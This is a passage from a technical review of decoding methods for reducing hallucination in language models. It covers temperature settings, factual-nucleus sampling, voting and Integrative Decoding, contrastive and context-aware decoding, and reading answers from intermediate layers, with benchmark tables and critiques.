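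Roig also reports that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, because a non-zero temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90 combinations (53%). But three of the four settings were non-zero. If temperature made no difference and all four settings were equally noisy, a non-zero setting would give the lowest rate about 75% of the time. Temperature zero gave the lowest rate in 42 combinations, nearly twice as many as chance would predict.

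However, the four settings are probably not equally noisy. Runs at temperature zero are nearly identical, so averaging eight of them removes much less random variation than averaging eight varied runs. The setting with the noisiest average will rank first, and also last, more often than its quality warrants. If the eight runs at temperature zero were identical and all the others independent, a non-zero setting would win about 61% of the time, or in 55 combinations. The actual count, 48, is still lower, but chance could explain the difference.

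The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that higher temperatures reduce fabrication, and if anything it slightly favours temperature zero. Contrary to Roig's claim, at least one strong model fabricated more often at a higher temperature. Given 128,000 tokens of documents on one hardware platform, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 7.7% of the time at temperature zero and 9.8% at temperature 1. A fairer test would choose one non-zero temperature in advance and compare it with zero, question by question.

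The evidence against temperature zero is much stronger when it comes to endless repetition. In greedy decoding, once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, nothing random can break the loop. Roig counted the answers that ran into the length limit:

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128K | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
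| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200K | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6, 200K | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200K | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

At 32,000 tokens, most models rarely or never looped at any temperature. Some answers counted as loops may have been long but coherent, though there is no obvious reason why such answers would become so much rarer at temperature 1.

Loops may also have affected the fabrication figures. The fabrication rate is an error rate, so a looping answer to a question about an invented entity might count as a fabrication. That would make temperature zero look worse on long documents than it is. Roig suggests that a repetition penalty could prevent loops without a higher temperature, but did not test one.

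### Temperature in other settings

The models in Roig's experiment had documents to read, but Fan and colleagues found similarly small effects in HalluHard, which tests recall. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature 1. For GLM-4.7 with thinking, the average was 77.1% at zero, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. The largest change within a single subject was in GLM-4.7's legal answers, where the rate fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and then rose to 69.4%, which looks more like noise than a trend. Fan and colleagues compared temperatures on only two models, partly because some providers fix the temperature or advise against changing it.

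Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with clinical prompts in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They put a fabricated detail into each prompt and counted a hallucination whenever the model elaborated on it. Rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average from 66% to 44%, but changing the temperature produced no significant improvement. This is what one would expect if the false detail makes a false continuation the most probable one, because a lower temperature would make the model more likely to produce it.

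Two newer tests found larger differences. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four older 7-billion-parameter models on medical and health questions and scored how closely the facts in each answer matched those in a reference answer. The scores of three instruction-tuned models changed little between temperatures 0 and 1. The score of the baseline, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on the other. Falcon-7B may spread its probability over more tokens, in which case sampling would more often pick a poor one. But the score measures similarity to a reference, so some of the drop could come from answers that were off topic but not false.

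The other test had results in both directions. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 synthetic résumés to suit job advertisements and counted errors such as adding a cloud service the candidate had never used.

| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Errors per résumé, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
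| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

A higher temperature seemed to help the model without safeguards and harm the one with them. The two-answer example suggests a reason. Without safeguards, the advertisement may make the invented skill the most probable continuation, so more random sampling would sometimes avoid it. The safeguards include instructions to keep to the facts, which could make the honest wording the most probable, so more random sampling would sometimes miss it.

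But the numbers are too small to confirm this explanation. The 95% confidence interval around 2.48 is about ±1.5, and the rise from 0.12 to 0.24 comes from six errors instead of three.

All these tests used temperatures between 0 and 1. At much higher temperatures, the text itself becomes incoherent. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of simulated consumer choices, reports erratic and nonsensical responses above a temperature of 1.8.

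A low temperature makes answers more repeatable even where it doesn't reduce errors. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), who work at the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, note in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that this can't prevent hallucinations caused by missing or incorrect knowledge in the model's weights. A model that has learned a wrong maintenance interval will give it every time, and an operator who takes consistency as a sign of accuracy might trust that answer more.

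### Factual-nucleus sampling

The evidence that randomness causes factual errors is stronger for older models. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave base models the start of a passage and checked the continuation against Wikipedia. Their main measure was the share of names in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant article. For a model with 530 billion parameters, this share was 33.3% with a top-p threshold of 0.9 and 20.9% with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding produced dull, repetitive text.

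Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise. They reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot yet be false, but the next few words can make them so. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore lowers the top-p threshold with each token in a sentence:

p(t) = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p the starting threshold, λ the decay factor and ω a lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.73 for the third. It reaches the lower limit of 0.3 at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 after a full stop.

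For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the results on factual prompts were:

| Decoding | Names not in the article | Continuations ending in repetition | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% | 0.88 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% | 0.78 |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% | 0.55 |

Diversity measures how many different four-word sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt. Decay alone produced text close to that of greedy decoding, with a repetition rate of 30.7%. Resetting the threshold at each new sentence cut the rate to 10.3%, and adding the lower limit of 0.3 cut it further to 7.1%.

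With the lower limit at 0.3, factual-nucleus sampling kept most of the factual advantage of greedy decoding with much less repetition. It also had a better trade-off between factuality and repetition than ordinary top-p with a lower fixed threshold. However, it was not clearly more factual than greedy decoding. Its best setting reached 39.3%, compared with 39.9% for greedy decoding.

The rule also uses position in the sentence as a rough proxy for the risk of a factual error. When a sentence begins with "In 1962", the model picks the date while the threshold is still high, and it may choose the last words of a long sentence almost greedily even when they carry little risk.

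*A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) still used the method as a baseline. The method is less necessary now. Most of the models in Roig's experiment rarely loop on shorter inputs, even at temperature zero, and randomness affects accuracy much less in recent models than Lee and colleagues found.

### Voting between samples

Sampling can also improve accuracy if the software draws several answers and compares them. Wang and colleagues introduced one such method, self-consistency, in 2023. The model works through a problem several times with some randomness, and the software returns the most common final answer.

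A majority vote over sampled answers can differ from greedy decoding because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose three lines lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 20%, and one leads to a wrong answer with a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding may well follow the 40% line, but the right answer has a total probability of 60% and is therefore favoured in a vote.

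With enough samples, the vote settles on the answer with the highest total probability. Like greedy decoding, it therefore works only when the correct option is the most probable one, but the options are whole answers instead of single tokens. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40% and the wrong samples all agree, the majority is right only 32% of the time. With more samples, the first figure rises and the second falls.

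Voting requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, but two biographies of the same person will rarely be identical. One solution, called Universal Self-Consistency, is to put all the samples into a single prompt and ask the model to pick the most consistent one. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this method in *Integrative Decoding* on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with greedy decoding, it changed the share of true answers on TruthfulQA by between −4.4 and +3.4 percentage points. On LongFact, where answers are long, the share of true claims fell slightly for all six models. Cheng and colleagues found that the models tended to choose whichever sample came first in the prompt.

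### Integrative Decoding

Cheng and colleagues' own method combines the samples one token at a time:

1. The model writes several answers to the question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. For each answer, the software builds a new input: the question, that answer, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more.
3. The model processes all these inputs in parallel and predicts the next token for each.
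4. The software adds up the log-probabilities from all the inputs and picks the token with the highest total.
5. It appends that token to every input and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the new answer is complete.

In symbols, the token at step t is

y(t) = argmax over v of Σⱼ log p(v | question, answer j, question, y(1) … y(t−1))

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a token scores well only if every input gives it some probability. Suppose one date has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 under two inputs, while another has 0.3 under both. The first date has the higher average, but the products are 0.009 and 0.09, so Integrative Decoding picks the second. This puts a claim that appears in only one of the earlier answers at a disadvantage. Earlier answers can also support the same claim in different words, because each one influences the prediction without the model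 having to copy it.

The method improved on greedy decoding for all six models:

| Model | True answers, TruthfulQA | True statements, Biographies | True claims, LongFact | Recall, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% | 75.6% → 77.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% | 70.7% → 77.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% | 61.1% → 68.5% |
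| Qwen2 7B | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% | 57.1% → 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% | 58.3% → 69.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% | 62.7% → 66.4% |

At least 99% of the answers on TruthfulQA were informative, so the gains there don't come from refusals. On Biographies, which asks for five achievements of a computer scientist, the gains were large for some models, but most of the statements from five of the six models were still false.

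On LongFact, most of the benefit of Integrative Decoding came from higher recall, measured as the number of true claims divided by 128. The share of false claims fell only slightly. For Mistral 7B, the averages imply that true claims per answer rose from roughly 78 with greedy decoding to 88 with Integrative Decoding, while false claims stayed at about 8.

With four samples, the method made Llama 3 8B take about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and Universal Self-Consistency made it take about 9 times as long. The gains in the table often required even more computation. Cheng and colleagues used 16 samples on LongFact, and on the other two benchmarks they used separate validation questions to choose the best number up to 16. Each doubling of the number of samples generally raised accuracy by roughly the same amount, but also about doubled the computation needed for sampling.

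### Errors that every sample shares

Voting and Integrative Decoding can remove an error only if the samples disagree about it. Huang and colleagues took questions that a tuned model had got wrong with at least 95% confidence and drew ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. For 68.4% of the errors, the same false name came back in repeated samples. A higher temperature would make the samples more varied, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that this does not consistently make disagreement a better sign of hallucination.

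Huang and colleagues also tested five ways of catching these confident errors without retraining, including self-consistency. When required to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, no method removed more than about 8% of the errors. Integrative Decoding was not one of the five, but it would probably have the same problem, because every earlier answer would support the same false name.

Such errors made up 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers. The models gave the other wrong answers with less confidence, so samples can differ more. Whether a vote corrects those answers depends on how often the right answer appears among the samples.

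## Contrasting the model with a weaker copy or with missing context

Unlike voting, contrastive decoding can sometimes correct an error that every sample shares, because it compares the model's prediction with a weaker one. Whether this makes answers more accurate depends on what makes the other prediction weaker. The method works best when the weaker prediction is made without a document that the user supplied, but the answers then repeat the document's errors.

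### Two models and a plausibility constraint

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to make long passages less repetitive and more coherent. They paired a large model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. One pair was OPT with 13 billion parameters and OPT with 125 million. The method works like this:

1. Both models read the same text and predict the next token.
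2. The software discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the top token's.
3. It scores each remaining token v as log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v).
4. It extends the text with high-scoring tokens and repeats the process. Li and colleagues kept the five best partial continuations at each step.

Step 2 is the plausibility constraint. An example with invented figures, again for "The capital of Australia is", shows why the method needs it:

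| Next token | Expert | Amateur | Score | Passes the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 71% | 80% | −0.12 | yes |
| Canberra | 26% | 10% | 0.96 | yes |
| umbrella | 0.001% | 0.0000001% | 9.2 | no |

Without the constraint, the answer would be "umbrella". Both models give it a very low probability, but the amateur's is 10,000 times lower, and the score depends only on the ratio. With the constraint, the answer is "Canberra". Li and colleagues give a real case in which "1961" was a correct continuation but the token "NetMessage" had the highest score, although its probability under the expert was three in a billion.

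The constraint also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero and many bad tokens would score higher. The constraint leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

At this setting, this protection also prevents contrastive decoding from correcting a model's most confident errors. If the expert gives its top token a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the output is the same as in greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding can also introduce errors when the amateur has learned the fact. If the amateur gave Canberra 40% instead of 10%, Canberra's score would fall to −0.43 and the method would choose Sydney.

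Li and colleagues' human judges preferred the method to top-p sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, but they did not check facts. The evidence that the method improves truthfulness is weak. Chuang and colleagues measured a large gain in truthful answers, but also many more refusals. In *Lower Layers Matter*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) contrasted the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. MC1 on TruthfulQA was 28.2%, compared with 37.0% for the smaller model with greedy decoding, and accuracy on school mathematics problems was 15.0%, compared with 21.6%. Scores on the three parts of FACTOR changed by −0.1 to +2.3 points. These two models may be too close in size, since Li and colleagues got better results with a larger gap.

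### Context-aware decoding

The weaker prediction can also come from the same model with less to read. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model once with the supplied document and once without it:

p(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × logit(y | document, question) − α × logit(y | question)]

Both predictions also take in the answer written so far. The strength α sets how much the difference between them counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Equivalently, the rule multiplies each token's probability with the document by (probability with the document / probability without it)^α, and then rescales.

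In one of their examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. Suppose "Two" has a probability of 60% with the document and 90% without it, while "Three" has 40% and 10%. At α = 1, the products are 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for "Two" and 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for "Three", so after normalizing, "Three" has a probability of 80%.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on summarizing news articles and answering questions about documents. They used an automatic score to measure how consistent the summaries were with the articles. In one question set, NQ-Swap, the document contains a substituted answer, such as a different person's name, and the model gets credit for repeating the substitute.

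| Test | LLaMA 30B | FLAN-T5 11B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, CNN-DM summaries | 76.8 → 87.8 | 90.4 → 93.1 |
| Consistency, XSum summaries | 47.7 → 66.4 | 29.8 → 35.0 |
| Questions, original documents | 23.8% → 34.0% | 85.5% → 82.5% |
| Questions, altered documents | 9.6% → 37.7% | 73.0% → 77.1% |

LLaMA is a base model, whereas FLAN-T5 was trained to follow instructions, which makes it closer to the models that organisations deploy. FLAN-T5's gains were much smaller, and it lost accuracy when the document was unaltered.

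Another weakness of the summary results is that some of the gain may have nothing to do with the article. Shi and colleagues generated the summaries with top-p sampling, and their formula makes sampling less random. At their setting of α = 0.5, the method would be the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.67 if the model gave every token the same probability without the article.

In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) removed this problem by using greedy decoding throughout. With Llama 3 70B, context-aware decoding no longer improved consistency on either news set (91.4 → 91.0 and 85.3 → 84.3). It still helped on TofuEval (76.7 → 83.9), which asks for summaries of dialogues on a given topic. In one TofuEval example, though, the model using this method continued the meeting transcript instead of summarising it, and invented a speaker who introduced colleagues.

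The second prediction also slows generation. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) measured 0.077 seconds per token on one graphics card, compared with 0.042 for ordinary decoding.

### When the document and the model agree

Wang and colleagues also found that context-aware decoding can greatly reduce accuracy. When they edited documents so that each contained the answer Llama 3 70B already gave from memory, the model's accuracy was 88.2% with greedy decoding and 64.0% with context-aware decoding. On TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions with supporting documents, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 54.6%.

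Such losses are possible because Shi and colleagues' formula has no plausibility constraint. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 95% with the document and 97% without it, while an irrelevant word from the document has a probability of 2% with it and 0.01% without it. At α = 1, the formula gives 0.93 for the right answer and 4 for the irrelevant word, so the irrelevant word ranks higher. When Wang and colleagues asked how many steps the CN Tower has, context-aware decoding produced the name of a man who had climbed them quickly.

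The paper's own method, AdaCAD, sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. This divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and at most 1, so α should be small when the document agrees with the model's memory. On the edited documents, AdaCAD kept accuracy at 86.4%. But on a sample of altered documents, it gained only 11 points over greedy decoding, while context-aware decoding gained 28.

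AdaCAD's average gain over greedy decoding comes almost entirely from the documents deliberately altered to create conflicts. On the other five question sets in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, it changed average accuracy by less than one point for each of the four models, raising it for two and lowering it for two. It does avoid most of the harm of context-aware decoding.

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) and *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), both from late 2026, repeat the comparison on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The two papers share their runs of the older methods, so they count as one replication. The scores below are averages, mostly of the word overlap between the model's answer and the one in the passage.

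| Method | Passages that contradict the usual answer | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

The loss on ordinary passages is much smaller here than in Wang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because their main results were for base models. Doubling the chosen strength increased this loss from 2.1 to 7.7 points.

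COIECD and No-Worse CAD are adaptive versions of context-aware decoding, but both still have the trade-off. Lee, Park and Lim's method, factorized contrastive decoding, makes two separate comparisons. The first replaces the passage with an unrelated passage, and the second replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The second comparison has little effect when the passage and the model's memory agree, so the method can give it more weight.

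Accept-or-Repair is simpler and works better. The model first answers normally, and the software keeps the answer if it appears in the passage. Otherwise, the software tries up to two contrastive decoders and returns the first answer that does appear there. On ordinary passages, this made only 4 of 24,639 correct answers wrong. The whole procedure processed 1.71 times as many tokens as plain sampling. Checking for an exact match suits names and dates, but it would reject many correct paraphrases in longer answers.

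### When the document is wrong

The altered documents in NQ-Swap are false, so a higher score means the model makes more false statements about the world. The same is true of FaithEval, one of the tests behind the middle column above, in which the passage supports a false option. The model chose that option 63.6% of the time with plain sampling, 73.7% with context-aware decoding and 80.4% with Accept-or-Repair.

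Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, explains why the formula cannot avoid this. If a passage contains a wrong date, removing the passage may lower that date's probability more than any other token's. The contrast then makes the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate. Accept-or-Repair goes further, because it rejects a replacement that matches the model's answer from memory if the passage favours another one. It therefore discards a correct answer from memory when the passage is wrong.

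When a question is about the present, a retrieved page may be out of date, and a stronger contrast would make the outdated answer more likely. Following the document is still right if the user wants a faithful summary. Huang recommends testing separately on passages that are correct, passages that are misleading and passages that omit the answer. Lee, Park and Lim report results for passages that omit the answer, with the model instructed to reply "unknown". Factorized contrastive decoding raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%, so the model still made up an answer to about half the questions.

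### Training the weaker copy to hallucinate

If there is no document, the developer needs another source of flawed predictions to contrast with the model's own. Induce-then-contrast decoding, a method from 2023, gets them by fine-tuning a copy of the model on false answers, leaving the original's weights unchanged. At each decoding step, the software subtracts the copy's log-probabilities from the original's, which penalises tokens the copy has learned to favour.

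Chen and colleagues reran the method with a copy trained on HaluEval, a dataset with 35,000 hallucinated samples:

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.1% → 61.8% | 70.4% → 72.0% | 59.2% → 60.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 55.3% → 62.6% | 74.5% → 75.8% | 60.4% → 60.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 37.0% → 45.1% | 64.7% → 65.2% | 56.6% → 56.6% |

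The TruthfulQA gains are large, even on MC1. The gains on FACTOR are smaller, at under two points on these two parts and 1.7 to 3.4 points on the third part, Expert. This may be because the copy learned what a typical false answer sounds like, which would help much more with TruthfulQA's familiar misconceptions than with a wrong date in an otherwise accurate passage. The model writes nothing in either test, so neither measures how many false statements it would generate.

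Chen and colleagues argue that simple subtraction can distort the original model's predictions. Huang makes the related point that the weakened copy may have lost ordinary language skill along with its accuracy, in which case the contrast favors fluent text as well as true text. Later methods mostly change how developers make the copy. *HICD* (2025) disperses the model's attention instead of fine-tuning the model, while *DHI* (2026) trains the copy on factual data with a modified objective.

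### The critique from image-and-text models

Researchers have tested the supposed mechanism most thoroughly in models that take images as well as text, which often mention objects that are not in the picture. The usual benchmark, POPE, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer to exactly half of them is yes. Visual contrastive decoding obtains its weaker prediction by adding noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction instead, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the parts of the image that received little attention in the early layers.

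Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute the improvements on POPE to two other causes. The first is a shift towards answering "yes". LLaVA-v1.5-7B mostly answers "no" when given a noisy image, so subtracting that prediction makes "yes" more likely whether or not the object is there. On one part of POPE, where the model originally answered "yes" only 39% of the time, visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt also raised accuracy on the first part, to 87.6%, and switching close calls to "yes" raised it to 89.6%.

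The other cause is the plausibility constraint, which can improve accuracy without any contrast. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", and the answer is then always right.

Yin and colleagues say that the constraint explains nearly all of the gain over sampling, but the share appears lower in their figures for visual contrastive decoding. Across three models and three sets of questions, the constraint alone produced between about half and nine-tenths of that method's gain, and roughly 70% overall. It did, however, produce more than the whole average gain of the other two methods.

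A second team, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They used the logit lens to read the log-odds of "yes" over "no" after each of the model's 32 layers, once with the clean image and once with the noisy one. The difference between the two readings is the shift that the contrast would add. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors, and these classifiers could detect a hallucinated "yes" by layer 12.

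Over the 257 hallucinated answers, the average shift was close to zero up to layer 12 and peaked at +17.9 at layer 19. Later layers reversed 81.5% of that peak, leaving an average shift of +3.3 towards "yes", the wrong direction. The remaining shift was in this direction for 96.5% of the hallucinated answers.

The gap between layers 12 and 19 is weaker evidence against the contrast than it seems. Layers add to a running sum, so a late shift can still be informed, and Bendre and colleagues call the gap "not decisive". The stronger evidence is that correct "yes" answers shifted by almost the same amount, +3.6. Adding the same constant to every question also worked better than the contrast. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for visual contrastive decoding. Bendre and colleagues chose that constant on the test questions, which inflates its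 accuracy, but using visual contrastive decoding's average shift as the constant still gave 86.5%.

Captions gave a similar result. The table shows the share of captions that mention at least one absent object:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
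| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The contrastive rows use sampling, so they do not show what the contrast would add to greedy decoding. In a separate experiment, Yin and colleagues added visual contrastive decoding to greedy decoding, which raised the share from 21.6% to 25.4%. Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size. On LLaVA, the share was 51.4% with the noise and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding.

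Self-introspective decoding is a partial exception. On LLaVA, it pushed correct answers towards "yes" more than hallucinated ones, and ranking answers by this shift would put a hallucination and a correct answer in the right order 69% of the time. Bendre and colleagues dismiss this because hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in the shift, but that figure would be low even for a useful signal, since only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations. The method seems to carry some information about hallucination in this model, though not enough to beat greedy decoding on captions.

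### What defenders say, and what carries over to text

The best defence of contrastive decoding comes from *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024), which predates both critiques. It proposes training a model to hallucinate and using it for the weaker prediction, and reports fewer hallucinations as a result. Bendre and colleagues found that the model still detects most objects in the noisy image, so the useful signal largely cancels in the subtraction. A copy trained to hallucinate might avoid this problem, but neither critique tested one. The layer-by-layer analysis also covers only one fairly old model and one benchmark. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey from August 2026, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

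The same baseline problem applies to text-only models. Any contrastive method that beats ordinary sampling may do so by reducing randomness, as the results on news summaries suggest. The 2026 comparisons of passage methods also used sampling as their baseline, so reduced randomness could explain part of their gains.

The push towards "yes" has no exact counterpart in open-ended questions, because adding a constant to every token's logit changes nothing. But a contrast can still favour one type of answer. For example, Chuang and colleagues recorded a rise in refusals, which also improved a benchmark score without supplying any facts.

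The finding that the contrast carries no useful signal probably does not apply to context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding removes all of the document's text from the prompt, whereas a noisy image still shows most of the objects. Lee, Park and Lim found that swapping in an unrelated passage sharply lowered the log-probability of the model's chosen tokens, typically by about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. Shi and colleagues' gains on altered documents were also over greedy decoding. Neither random noise nor a general preference for some type of answer would make a model name the particular person substituted in a document.

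Contrasts with a smaller model or a copy trained to hallucinate are more vulnerable to the critique when the model answers from memory. Induce-then-contrast decoding improves on greedy decoding on TruthfulQA. Greedy decoding is already deterministic, so reduced randomness cannot explain the gains, but a preference for a certain style of answer could. A direct test would replace the trained copy's contribution with noise of the same size, or with that of a copy trained on true answers in the same style, and check whether the gains disappear.

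## Whether the correct answer is already present in intermediate layers

The weaker prediction in a contrast can also come from one of the model's own earlier layers. Methods that take a token directly from such a layer, or compare its prediction with the final one, rely on the assumption that the layer holds usable evidence about facts. This is partly true. In small open models, researchers can read the correct answer from intermediate layers for a minority of the questions the model gets wrong. But they find it by checking for an answer they already know, which a decoder can't do.

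### Three ways to read a layer

The logit lens treats the vector after an intermediate layer as if the remaining layers added nothing. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give two reasons why this misreads early layers. First, the remaining layers may add something substantial to every vector regardless of the text, and the output map may depend on that addition. Second, the way vectors encode information drifts from layer to layer, but training fits the output map only to vectors from the last layer.

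The lens's errors can be large. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter one differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read.

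Their alternative, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the form that the output map expects:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Each layer ℓ has its own matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ). Researchers train them so that the result matches the model's final probabilities, and keep the model's own weights fixed. This removes most of the bias. However, because the training target is the model's output, the tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

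A probe is a small classifier trained on intermediate vectors labelled with the correct answers. It can pick up information that the output map would miss. But *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that high probe accuracy is often easy to achieve because the vectors have so many dimensions. A probe may also succeed using information that the model itself never uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the logit lens can miss information that the model does use, because that information may never appear as a top token.

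### How an answer forms across the layers

Early layers mostly produce generic guesses. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. The logit lens instead showed mostly rare tokens at the top of the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the lens misreading those layers.

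Facts take more layers to appear. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, correctly gave a one-token answer, that token first became the top-ranked token at about layer 20 on average. For longer answers, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 25, and the tokens after it did so at earlier layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the tokens of a three-token answer first reached the top rank at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The right layer for reading a fact therefore varies even within a single answer.

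In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) found a sharper transition without using the output map. Rana asked four instruction-tuned models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, such as countries and languages. For each answer, Rana averaged the vectors from all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. A new question counted as readable at a layer if its vector was closest to the average for the answer the model went on to give. In Llama 3.1 8B, the readable share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other models had similar jumps between 47% and 71% of the way through the network.

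Wrong answers settle in the same way as right ones, so the jump doesn't indicate whether an answer is true. Rana then tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the vector from the average for the wrong answer towards the average for the right one. This corrected at most 1% of them before the jump, but 83% to 97% near the end of the network. However, shifting the vector towards a third answer, chosen at random, produced that answer 82% to 95% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses this part of the vector, but not that the right answer was already present.

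Rana calls an error a near miss when the model answers an open question wrongly but picks the right option in at least three of four multiple-choice versions. Near misses are better evidence that a model holds the fact. They made up 52% to 60% of the errors of the three larger models, but 6% for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which is about what random guessing would produce. In near misses, the average for the right answer was typically the closest or second closest to the vector at the jump, compared with fourth to eighth closest in other errors.

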